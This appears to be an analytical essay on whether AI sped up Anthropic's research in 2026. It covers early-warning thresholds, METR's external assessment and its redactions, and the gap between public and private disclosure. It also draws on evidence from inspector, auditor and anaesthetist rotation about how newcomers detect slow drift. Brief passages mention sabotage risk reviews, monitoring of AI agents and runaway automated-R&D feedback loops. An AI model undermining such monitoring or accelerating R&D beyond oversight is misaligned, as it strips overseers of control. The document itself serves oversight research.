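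The harm a false alarm does depends on how the lab responds. When the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and tests of how its models behave. The company commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Most of these precautions would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms.

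Anthropic does not define how likely or how soon a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. One executive might act on a 30% chance within two years, while another might wait for a 90% chance within six months. Outsiders also can't check the forecast behind the November decision because, as Zinner points out, the company did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts for future models.

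### How a slow drift can pass unnoticed

If a threshold doesn't give dates for its reference period, the baseline can include part of the speed-up that the threshold is meant to detect. Suppose the invented lab releases a model every two months and counts each release as a generation, so three generations take six months. If managers decide that AI's help became significant at the start of year 2, the baseline is 1.0 and a doubling means a pace of 2.0. If they choose the start of year 3, the second half of year 2 becomes the fastest extended period without significant AI help. The average pace in that period was 1.7, so the threshold rises to 3.4, which the lab never reaches.

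Judgements about what caused a speed-up can therefore change the baseline as well as the decision about whether a threshold has been met. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI was helping to sustain the faster pace. On that view, the faster pace of 2025 could count as the baseline rate that would have to double to meet the threshold.

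Testing models one at a time can hide the total change in research speed. In June, METR (2026) found results consistent with Mythos 5 being a "roughly on-trend" advance. In September, Anthropic judged in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". Both judgements may have been correct, but if the trend itself is getting steeper, a model can match it and still add to the acceleration. If each of five successive models makes research 15% faster than the last, the pace roughly doubles (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). A system card could show the total by comparing every new model's effect with the same earlier period.

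Requiring certainty about the cause would add further delay, because a drift begins with small effects that have many possible explanations. In the first quarter of the invented lab's drift, the pace rises by only 0.2, and new chips or a few good hires could explain all of it. Anthropic requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible", which suits this problem better than requiring proof. But staff who set a high standard for plausibility could still cause the same delay.

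The threshold also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely, which creates another gap. A reviewer who waits until the end of year 3 to confirm the invented lab's doubling will find that the pace has been flat for a year. The reviewer could reasonably doubt further acceleration and conclude that the lab has not crossed the threshold, even though its pace has doubled. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions. For instance, a lab could start a formal review when its pace reached 1.25 times that of a named year, and only then investigate the cause.

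## The 2026 outside assessment of research speed at Anthropic

While Anthropic was deciding whether it had crossed its research threshold, METR was using the company's records to study its research speed. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment and a review of what Anthropic had said about research speed in August. The two documents allow a rare comparison of what a lab told the public, what it wrote in private, and what an outside group concluded from much of the same evidence.

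### Eleven weeks with the company's records

Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

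According to Brinsa, one of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. If two models reach staff six months apart and differ by 10 index points, the pace is 20 points a year. If the company then delays the second model's public release by two extra months for safety testing, the public release dates are eight months apart and the pace appears to be 15 points a year.

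Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic therefore had some control over what METR studied as well as what it could publish.

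METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions, a pressure that is harder to remove.

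### How much faster the index rose

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Any such index has to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Under the alternatives METR tried, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of them fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show whether Anthropic's pace had barely increased or nearly tripled.

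When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise only corrects them and 1.4 may be the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' results could distort the comparison and 1.9 might still be a good estimate for Anthropic.

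Anthropic may also have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its pace in the reference period was a fifth below normal, an acceleration of 1.9 relative to that period would be only about 1.5 relative to its normal pace.

Results from the newest unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card implied an acceleration ratio of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. If there had been only a one-off jump, the ratio should have fallen as later models arrived. A few good models could still produce this increase without a lasting change.

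Most of the METR team judged, from all the evidence rather than the index alone, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the reference period. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to broader ability in the real world.

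That range starts at 1.3, above the lowest index estimate of 1.1. Presumably the other evidence made METR doubt that research had barely accelerated, but readers can see little of that evidence.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

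The interviews show why this is hard to settle. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding an idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and both could be right about their own part of the company.

AI's contribution can also be expressed by comparing Anthropic's current pace with what it would be without AI, rather than with its past pace. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. The table applies the same calculation to METR's range, and also shows the result if AI caused only half of the increase.

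| Current pace (old pace = 1) | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's effect if it caused 50% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 times | 1.13 times |
| 2.0 | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |
| 3.0 | 2.14 times | 1.50 times |

These figures assume that the old pace would have continued without any of the new causes. If research was getting harder over that time, the pace without AI would have been lower and AI's effect larger.

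Staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold labour uplift would imply a speed-up of 2.2 in the toy model and 3.9 by Greenblatt's formula, the two conversions described earlier. Cotra finds the staff's answer less extreme than it sounds. She estimates that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps 10 after several months, because faster researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner.

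METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

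Readers must trust METR more for some findings than for others. For the index, they have the estimate, the interval and the results of alternative analyses, so they can at least see how fragile the number is. The 80% share is a guess, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The same is true of METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing return would obviously prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can therefore check almost none of what may be the most important claim for anyone planning ahead.

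The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Reading the full report would give someone better grounds for a judgement, but might not narrow their range of estimates much.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

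The reason is plausible, since a description of what made research faster could serve as instructions for a competitor. But it is a weaker reason to withhold the details from a judge who would keep them private. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see the whole report, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

### Two versions of the August statement

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga and other outlets repeated this, reporting that the company's research speed had not doubled.

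The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

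The measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. If the 1.97 had about as much random error as METR's estimate from the index, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2, before allowing for Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high. Most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that a doubling was still some way off. The statement was true of the central estimate, but it left out that a true figure above 2 was nearly as likely as one below.

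METR's headline of "about twice as fast" does not by itself contradict the August sentence. Anthropic's factor compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's compared current progress with past progress. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's own effect is a factor of about 1.67, which is below 2. METR's evidence also ran until the end of October, while the August report described the company as of 15 July. The fairer criticism of Anthropic is that it included the uncertainty in one version and left it out of the other.

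A one-month lag between the evidence and the report also matters more as research speeds up, because at twice the old pace, it leaves out as much progress as a two-month lag did before.

The public version did contain other signs of the change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted the company's statement that it was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum discussion of the report, notes that the company's chart showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line, though not by enough to meet the company's definition of a doubling. A careful reader could have learned that research was accelerating, but not how close the company thought it might be to the threshold.

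### An early warning at low risk

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic described a doubling as a "potential early warning" in the August report. The acute danger it had in mind was a feedback loop that would multiply *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

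If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, a thousandfold gain in one year equals about 3.1 ordinary years of progress, and a ten-billionfold gain equals about 10.5. The pace METR thought most likely is well below this range. But a tripled pace, which would not have surprised METR, would give a 729-fold gain, close to the bottom of the range, so the pace alone can't justify the agreement that risk was low.

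Direct tests of the models also supported the low rating. In CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to find the root causes of real technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2, the unreleased model in the August report, diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so these scores understate how much of the company's everyday troubleshooting a model could do.

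METR's view is also relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's November filings. If the threshold was crossed in July, the company took up to four months to announce it. But METR said only that a July crossing was plausible, not that Anthropic should have been certain in August.

### Sceptical and alarmed readings

Commentators mostly accepted METR's central finding but disagreed about how much to conclude from it. Lorica considered it significant but stressed that METR did not have unrestricted access, that the estimate falls sharply when other labs' models are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Brinsa was more troubled by how little of the evidence outsiders could see and how late they saw it.

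A sceptic could go further than either and point out that the lowest index estimate is 1.1, the reference period may have been slow, the benchmarks are approaching their ceiling and the attribution to AI is a guess. These points would matter less if METR's redacted evidence were strong, but a sceptic cannot check it. A sceptic is left with METR's reputation and McCandlish's agreement, which carries some weight because he had seen the evidence, although he is not independent.

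At the other extreme, Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such a projection needs evidence that the pace will keep rising, and METR's figures cover only one change of pace over one year. Anthropic's internal forecasts for a future model might have provided some of that evidence. Anthropic showed them to METR but redacted the details from the public report.

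The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, had revised its estimates shortly before METR's report. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's favourite new method estimates how quickly *uplift minus one* doubles and extrapolates from that rate. A coding uplift of 2 would become 3 after one doubling, 5 after two and 9 after three. In August the new methods moved the group's forecast only slightly earlier. After METR's report, Mowshowitz judged that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known.

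### Did insiders miss the change?

The cautious August wording looks at first like a case of continuous observers failing to notice a slow change. Anthropic's staff had lived through every month of the acceleration, and the company told the public that its research speed had not doubled. Other evidence also supports this reading. In May, METR had faulted Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a speed-up short of full automation, and in its November prospectus the company admitted that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

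But the private version makes the August wording weaker evidence that its writers missed the change. They had an estimate close to 2, considered a doubling plausible, and had measured the change about as well as METR did from the same figures. What they published did not match what they knew, which is a failure of disclosure.

Anthropic's leaders had also been warning about the trend for months. In May, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), although he said he had reached this view from public information. In June, the company reported that AI had already begun to speed up its development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic argued that the world should keep open the option to slow down or pause. The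 Council on Foreign Relations replied that the company had understated the risks. On 12 September, while METR's study was under way, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

Such warnings show that insiders saw the direction of the change, but not that they knew its size. They could have been alarmed about the future and still underestimated how much research had already sped up. The best dated estimate from inside the company is in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which, according to Mowshowitz, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That is somewhat below METR's overall figure, but close to the 1.67 that METR's numbers imply for AI's own effect.

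Several well-informed outsiders made forecasts that were further off. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Even if Greenblatt meant AI's effect alone, his highest figure is well below 1.67.

Outsiders had reasons to discount what insiders told them. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 for heavy users of its AI, with an average above 3. A participant in a forum discussion that wunan started did not believe the numbers, because METR's first trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That was a sensible lesson from the 2025 evidence, but by the autumn of 2026 it may have made outsiders too slow to accept that the tools had improved. This would be nearly the reverse of a shifting baseline,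 because they would have held on to an old finding while conditions changed.

Public data were also ambiguous. In the spring, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up.

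Some people working from public information did better. By April, Epoch AI had found faster progress on three of its four measures, although it linked the change to reasoning models rather than automated research. In July, Kwa inferred from Anthropic's published code figures that labour uplift was above 2. Mowshowitz thought the November report confirmed what had obviously been happening.

The episode gives little support to the premise that insiders can miss gradual changes in research speed. People inside Anthropic noticed the acceleration, though they disagreed about its cause and described it cautiously in public, while many outsiders underestimated it. But the episode doesn't refute the premise, because the warnings came from leaders and official documents, and most employees may have had a different impression of the company's overall pace. Their Slack answers were about their own speed,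 so they can't show whether anyone's sense of a normal month had changed.

### Access, independence or a fresh eye

METR was an outside reviewer, but it already knew Anthropic from earlier work. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October 2025, months before it finished the study of research speed. In March 2026 it reviewed a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version, and in May it reviewed the February risk report. METR staff have also tested how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents. If fresh observers are better at noticing slow change, METR as an organisation had lost much of that advantage by August.

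METR most likely changed its view because it gained access to Anthropic's internal record, including training metrics and the scores of unreleased models. Before the study, its team was just as independent and had a fresher perspective, but had not expected a substantial acceleration. Access doesn't explain the whole change, because time had also passed and a continuing speed-up leaves more evidence every month.

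METR's independence seems to have affected what it reported more than what it found. Anthropic put its estimate just below 2, and METR got 1.97 from the company's figures. METR argued that "roughly two" was the more informative description and made the disagreement public. It could also report that most of its best evidence was missing, which a company has little incentive to say about itself.

With more access, METR learned far more in the larger study than Jurkovic and colleagues did in their October review of another part of the same risk report, but it could publish a smaller share of its evidence. The October review relied on a single internal document, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Publication restrictions have little effect when reviewers have seen little confidential information.

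METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 may have served the same purpose as a fresh perspective, because a reviewer with a fixed reference period and dated scores does not need to remember how fast the company used to be. The same method would help Anthropic's own analysts just as much, which may be why the two groups' figures were so close.

One study can't separate these explanations, because METR had all its access at once and nobody else examined the same records. A better test would give identical records to three groups: long-serving staff, reviewers who already know the company, and people who have never worked with it. Each group would write down an estimate before talking to the others. A second set of three matching groups would make the same estimate from public data alone. Differences within each set would show the effect of familiarity, and differences between the sets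 would show the effect of access.

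## What newcomers and rotated inspectors find that regulars do not

Nobody has given the same lab records to newcomers and long-serving staff, but other fields have compared the two groups for decades. Inspectorates, audit firms and hospitals often replace one qualified person with another at the same site and record what the replacement finds.

*Rotation*, the planned replacement of such people, could help in three ways. Newcomers may notice things that regulars have stopped seeing. They also have weaker ties to the people under inspection, and so less reason to go easy on them. Regulars may also work more carefully if they know a successor will soon review their work. Only the first of these effects can counter a shifting baseline, so it matters which ones a study has measured.

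### Restaurants and factories

The clearest evidence that newcomers notice more than regulars comes from restaurant hygiene inspections in Florida. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

Inspectors differ in strictness, so a single change of inspector proves little. The records are useful because the same inspector can be new to some restaurants and a regular at others. In the invented example below, inspector B is 25% stricter than inspector A, and both report 15% more violations on a first visit than on a second.

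| Change of inspector | Regular's second visit | Newcomer's first visit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hands over to B | 8.0 violations | 11.5 violations | 1.44 |
| B hands over to A | 10.0 violations | 9.2 violations | 0.92 |

Either row alone is misleading because it mixes the effect of a first visit with the difference in strictness. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root cancels that difference and leaves 1.15, the true effect of a first visit. Jin and Lee's figure of 13% to 18% also accounts for each inspector's own criteria.

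Improvement at the restaurants can't explain the result, because it would leave the newcomer less to find. Restaurants might also learn what their regular inspector cares about and neglect the rest, so that a newcomer with different habits would find more without paying closer attention. That explanation is harder to rule out, but Jin and Lee think the likely cause is greater attention on the first visit.

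The effect was smaller in factory audits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that bought the factories' goods. Audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 compared with the average of 6.5. The reported significance level (p = 0.03) implies a range from almost no reduction to about 7%.

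Real improvement at the factories was a much bigger complication. Auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth, regardless of who did the audit. A returning auditor can never do a factory's first audit, so simply comparing new and returning auditors would have attributed much of this improvement to familiarity. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many it had already had.

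They also allowed for the auditors' skill, measured by their years at the company, training, education and age. Unlike Jin and Lee, they did not allow for each auditor's strictness. If lenient auditors returned to the same factories more often, some of the 4% could be due to their leniency rather than to the repeat visit. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes this less likely.

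Short and colleagues suggest that returning factory auditors may find fewer violations because they concentrate on problems they found last time, or because they come to identify with the managers, but the data do not show which. Who paid for the audit mattered more than whether the auditor had been there before. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

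Both groups of inspectors compared a site with a written list of violations. A newcomer can see that a fire exit is locked without knowing whether it was locked last year. To tell whether research has sped up, an observer must also know the earlier pace, which a newcomer may have no way to judge. These studies therefore support using newcomers to find existing faults more than to detect change.

### Partner rotation in company audits

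Each year, an audit firm examines a company's accounts in an audit led by one partner. A new lead partner can check the accounts from earlier years and may discover that they were wrong. American law requires lead partners to leave a company's audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Before a 2002 reform, the limit was seven years, followed by two away.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified changes of audit partner from the names given in some public letters between companies and the financial regulator. After a rotation, companies discovered and announced more errors in past accounts, but the study found no evidence that new accounts contained errors more or less often. One would expect this if the new partner found mistakes that the previous partner had missed or accepted.

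A larger study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found much less evidence that changing partners affects audit quality. It used confidential records from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covering 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. Like the study by Laurion and colleagues, it found more announcements of past errors in a new partner's first two years. But its other measures of audit quality showed no clear change as partners stayed longer.

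One of those measures was *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that rests on accounting entries instead of cash received or paid. The study could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets for each year a partner stayed. But accruals are only an indirect sign of audit quality. A more direct measure is the rate of major faults found in the audit firms' own inspections, which rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure, from an average of 8.8%. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and Gipper and colleagues hesitate to read much into it.

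Rotating the lead partner may also change too little of the audit team to have a large effect. The median lead partner in their data worked 293 hours on an audit, or 4.5% of the total, and most of the people who did the rest could stay when the partner left. Corrections of past accounts were more likely when a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, which suggests that replacing more of the staff brings a fresher look.

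Early departures make the comparison harder. About 38% of partner changes within a firm came before the five-year limit, and those not explained by retirement or another ordinary cause were more likely after a serious failure in the accounts or the audit. A study that treated these early changes like any other rotation could mistake a result of bad auditing for an effect of the new partner. Compulsory rotations avoid most of this problem because the law sets the date in advance.

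### A new firm and its first year

Changing the whole audit firm brings in new people but loses more knowledge. Gipper and colleagues examined 431 such changes. The new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls, but the regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find the new firm's audit inadequate. New auditors may therefore notice faults the old firm had tolerated and miss others because they do not yet understand the business.

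Firms worked many more hours and charged lower fees in the first years with a new client. They could recover most of the extra cost over the first partner's term, but only if the client stayed. A rule that forced clients to change firms often would make firms pay that cost repeatedly.

The regulator's own figures show a strong link between a new firm and the discovery of serious errors. According to PCAOB's *Data Points*, 29% of companies that had to withdraw and correct past accounts between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditor in the previous year. Among companies in general, 11% changed auditor in a year. PCAOB (2025) puts the overall rate of such corrections at about 3% a year. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 8% for companies that had just changed auditor and 2.4% for the rest:

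0.03 × 0.29 / 0.11 ≈ 0.08

0.03 × 0.71 / 0.89 ≈ 0.024

A company with troubled accounts may dismiss its auditor, or its auditor may resign, before the errors become public. The trouble would then have caused the change of auditor, so the threefold difference doesn't measure the value of a fresh look.

### Social ties and the expected successor

Chinese records give better evidence about what happens before a newcomer arrives. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied *audit adjustments*, the corrections that auditors make to a company's accounts before publication. Adjustments became more frequent in both the departing partner's last year and the successor's first, which suggests that audits were more demanding in those years.

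A partner in the final year before rotation has had plenty of time to get used to the client, so a newcomer's fresh view can't explain the extra corrections. The partner may have wanted to leave nothing embarrassing for a successor to find, or may have had less to lose by annoying the client. Either way, the scheduled rotation changed how a regular behaved.

Social ties can survive an absence. China lets an audit partner return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners who came back tended to treat these clients more favourably. Companies that had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back. Two years away should restore some of a partner's ability to notice problems, so favourable treatment after the break suggests that the relationship is the cause.

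A new audit partner who is close to the departing one may also be a weak check. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China raise doubts about whether rotation works. If the departing partner helped the new one's career, the new partner has a reason not to point out the old partner's mistakes.

Banks use short absences for the same purpose. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve issued guidance calling for employees in sensitive positions, such as traders, to be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does their work. A long enough absence can expose many frauds, because the person hiding a loss has to keep altering records or answering awkward questions.

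The rule can also deter fraud, since employees know in advance that a colleague will handle their accounts. Neither effect requires the colleague to be more observant. But nobody checks the work if the employee can keep doing it remotely, or if it waits two weeks for their return. Compulsory leave preserves more knowledge than rotation because the regular employee comes back. It is a precaution based mainly on past frauds, with no measured effect comparable to the restaurant results.

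Supervisors also rotate their own staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, limits the lead examiner at a large bank to about five years there. A main purpose is to keep examiners from becoming too sympathetic to the bank. California applies a similar idea to whole firms. Every six years, companies there must change the firm that checks their greenhouse gas reports, according to Short and colleagues.

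### Anaesthetists who take over during an operation

Medicine offers a test in which the observer has almost no social ties to what is observed. In 1982, Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues examined 1,089 reports of mistakes and equipment failures during anaesthesia that had harmed or could have harmed patients. In 96 of them, a second anaesthetist had relieved the first during the operation. The newcomer discovered a problem in 28 of these cases, and the change of staff helped to cause a problem in 10 cases.

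These cases suggest that, even within a single operation, a newcomer can see what a regular has missed. Taking over also prompts people to check the patient, the drugs and the equipment, so some discoveries may have come from the check itself. A regular who made the same check every hour might have found some of the problems too.

The counts can't show whether relief made operations safer overall. They come from incidents that people remembered and reported, with no count of the operations in which relief changed nothing. Staff may also have been more willing to describe a colleague catching an error than a botched handover.

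A later study by Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) instead followed 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada. In 5,941 cases, one anaesthetist handed the patient over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

Long and difficult operations are more likely to outlast a shift, so some difference would appear even if handovers were harmless. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients and operations reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 6.8, and unrecorded differences could account for some of the rest. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario, also linked handovers to more deaths, but it has the same weakness.

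Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,817 patients in 12 German hospitals either to a complete handover between anaesthetists or to one anaesthetist throughout. Within 30 days, about 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The 2.5-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 6.8 points fewer to 1.9 points more with a handover).

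The trial is better evidence about cause, and it makes harm as large as the Ontario estimate unlikely for similar patients in similar hospitals. Its results are still consistent with a small harm or a moderate benefit. The handovers were planned as part of the trial, so they may have gone better than hurried handovers at the end of a long day.

These studies all concern an anaesthetist who hands over a case and does not return. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, a review of the research, also excludes short breaks after which the original anaesthetist returns. A colleague who covers such a break can look at the patient afresh, and the person who knows the case best is back a few minutes later.

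### The clogged filters at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle shifted. They discovered that boric acid from the cooling water had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

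There had been signs of the leak for years. Boric acid and rust were clogging the filters on monitors that checked the air around the reactor for radiation. Staff went from changing these filters about once a month to changing them as often as every other day. They also repeatedly washed boric acid off the plant's air coolers. In 1999, laboratory tests found rust particles in the filter deposits, which should have prompted staff to ask what was corroding. Staff installed extra equipment to clean the air, but the leak continued.

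Going from one filter a month to one every two days is about a fifteenfold increase. If the increase had been steady over two years, the staff would have changed only about 12% more filters each month than the month before. They also had an innocent explanation for the deposits. Joints above the lid had leaked boric acid in the past, so each new deposit looked like more of a problem they already knew about.

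The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations *resident inspectors* at nuclear plants to watch daily operations. The inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the clogged filters and dirty coolers but did not recognise what these meant. Being independent of the company did not stop them from treating the signs as routine.

The NRC's task force reported in September 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors. It also found that the plant had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not combined the information it already had. After its own investigation, the company blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulations required, which led people to accept worsening conditions.

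Habit was only part of the failure. Managers also had reasons to avoid a long shutdown, and nobody put together the separate pieces of evidence that the inspectors had. The hole was found because a repair went wrong, not because a newcomer noticed it. The repair took place during inspections that the NRC had demanded after finding cracked nozzles at other plants.

The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site to protect their objectivity. A limit that long may not bring in a newcomer during a change like the one at Davis-Besse, where the filters clogged for about three years. If inspectors serve full seven-year terms that start at random times, a given post has a 43% chance of changing hands during any three years. For a one-year change, such as the recent speed-up at Anthropic, even a five-year term would bring in a newcomer only one time in five.

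A new inspector would also have needed to know what was normal. Someone who arrived at Davis-Besse in 2001 with no experience elsewhere might have thought it normal to change filters every other day, like the young fishers in the Gulf of California who had never seen the old catches. An inspector who had worked at a similar plant or read the old maintenance logs could have seen how unusual this was. Very few people have watched the internal pace of more than one leading AI lab, so an outsider at a lab will usually need its old logs.

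### When rotation costs more than it finds

A newcomer who finds more problems on the first visit may still find fewer over a whole term. Suppose a new inspector finds 5% more problems than the regular would have on the first visit, but 6% fewer on the second and 3% fewer on the third, because it takes time to learn how the site works. Rotation would then reduce the total found over the three visits, even though a study of first visits would show a gain. The Florida comparison uses an inspector's first visit, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

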